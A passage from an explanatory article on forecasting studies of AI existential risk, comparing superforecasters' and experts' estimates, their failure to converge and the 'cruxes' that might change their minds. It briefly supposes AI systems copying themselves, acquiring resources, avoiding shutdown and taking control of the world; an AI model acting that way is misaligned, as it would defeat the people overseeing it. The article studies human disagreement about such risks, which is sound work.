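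This undermines the simple argument that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk should prevail because superforecasters are more accurate. It also undermines the opposite argument, that the experts' estimates should prevail because they forecast AI benchmarks better. Only a handful of the 38 questions were about AI, and accurately forecasting a mathematics score is little evidence that someone can judge whether a capable system would harm anyone.

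But the result doesn't rule out a relationship between skill and beliefs about risk. With 169 participants, only a correlation of about 0.15 or more, in either direction, would be statistically significant. Measurement error can also make a real correlation look weaker. In an invented example, if the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk were 0.25, but only 30% of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, the expected correlation would be 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14. A study of this size could easily fail to detect it.

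The questions were also a poor test. According to Morris, experts and superforecasters had often given similar answers to short-term questions even when they disagreed strongly about existential risk. The outcomes of those questions therefore could not show which group was right.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also funded the project.

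Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reported that each group learned to summarize the other's arguments well, but the estimates barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

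An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. One commenter objected that this definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. In many of his scenarios, AI took control of the world but kept some people alive, and the economy grew enormously. The groups also disagreed about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

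Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would become less worried if several more years of progress passed without one.

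Even so, the institute calculated that the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If the groups had known of a question likely to bring them together, they would probably have disagreed less to begin with. The 5% figure also understates how much several answers together could narrow the gap, because the institute did not ask participants how they would respond to combinations.

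The two groups were waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about progress in making AI do what people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power, since theoretical arguments had not convinced them. Both groups would also change their estimates if peers they trusted changed theirs.

Most of the questions remain open until 2030. The many record benchmark scores since 2023 have probably done little to settle the dispute, because neither group considered AI's near-term economic effects, or most advances in its abilities, strong evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

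Commenters disagreed about what the failure to converge implied. One thought that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. A participant from the concerned group replied that the organizers had chosen the sceptics for their scepticism, and that several people in his own group had equally good records. The XPT is better evidence against the experts' arguments, because its superforecasters were not chosen for scepticism and the experts still failed to persuade them. However, the superforecasters also failed to persuade the experts.

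### A disagreement about how fast the world changes

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within the next thousand years.

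The two groups differed most over how long AI would take to replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do great harm, and that some tasks would continue to require people for a long time. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group's precedent was the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents.

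Both are outside views, and nothing in either precedent shows which one fits AI better. The sceptics' precedent has far more cases behind it, but few of them involve anything more intelligent than people. The concerned group's precedent does involve a gap in intelligence, but humans weren't designed to serve mammoths, whereas AI is designed to serve people.

Experts and superforecasters may no longer disagree about when AGI will arrive as much as they did in 2022. In the institute's 2026 panel the two groups' medians were only three years apart, compared with 14 years in the XPT, though the definitions and participants were different. But people who expect AGI at about the same time can still disagree about its dangers, since the sceptics of 2023 also expected powerful AI this century.

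Some forecasters who gave low estimates of AI risk still considered it a priority. When the XPT's participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the later project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".
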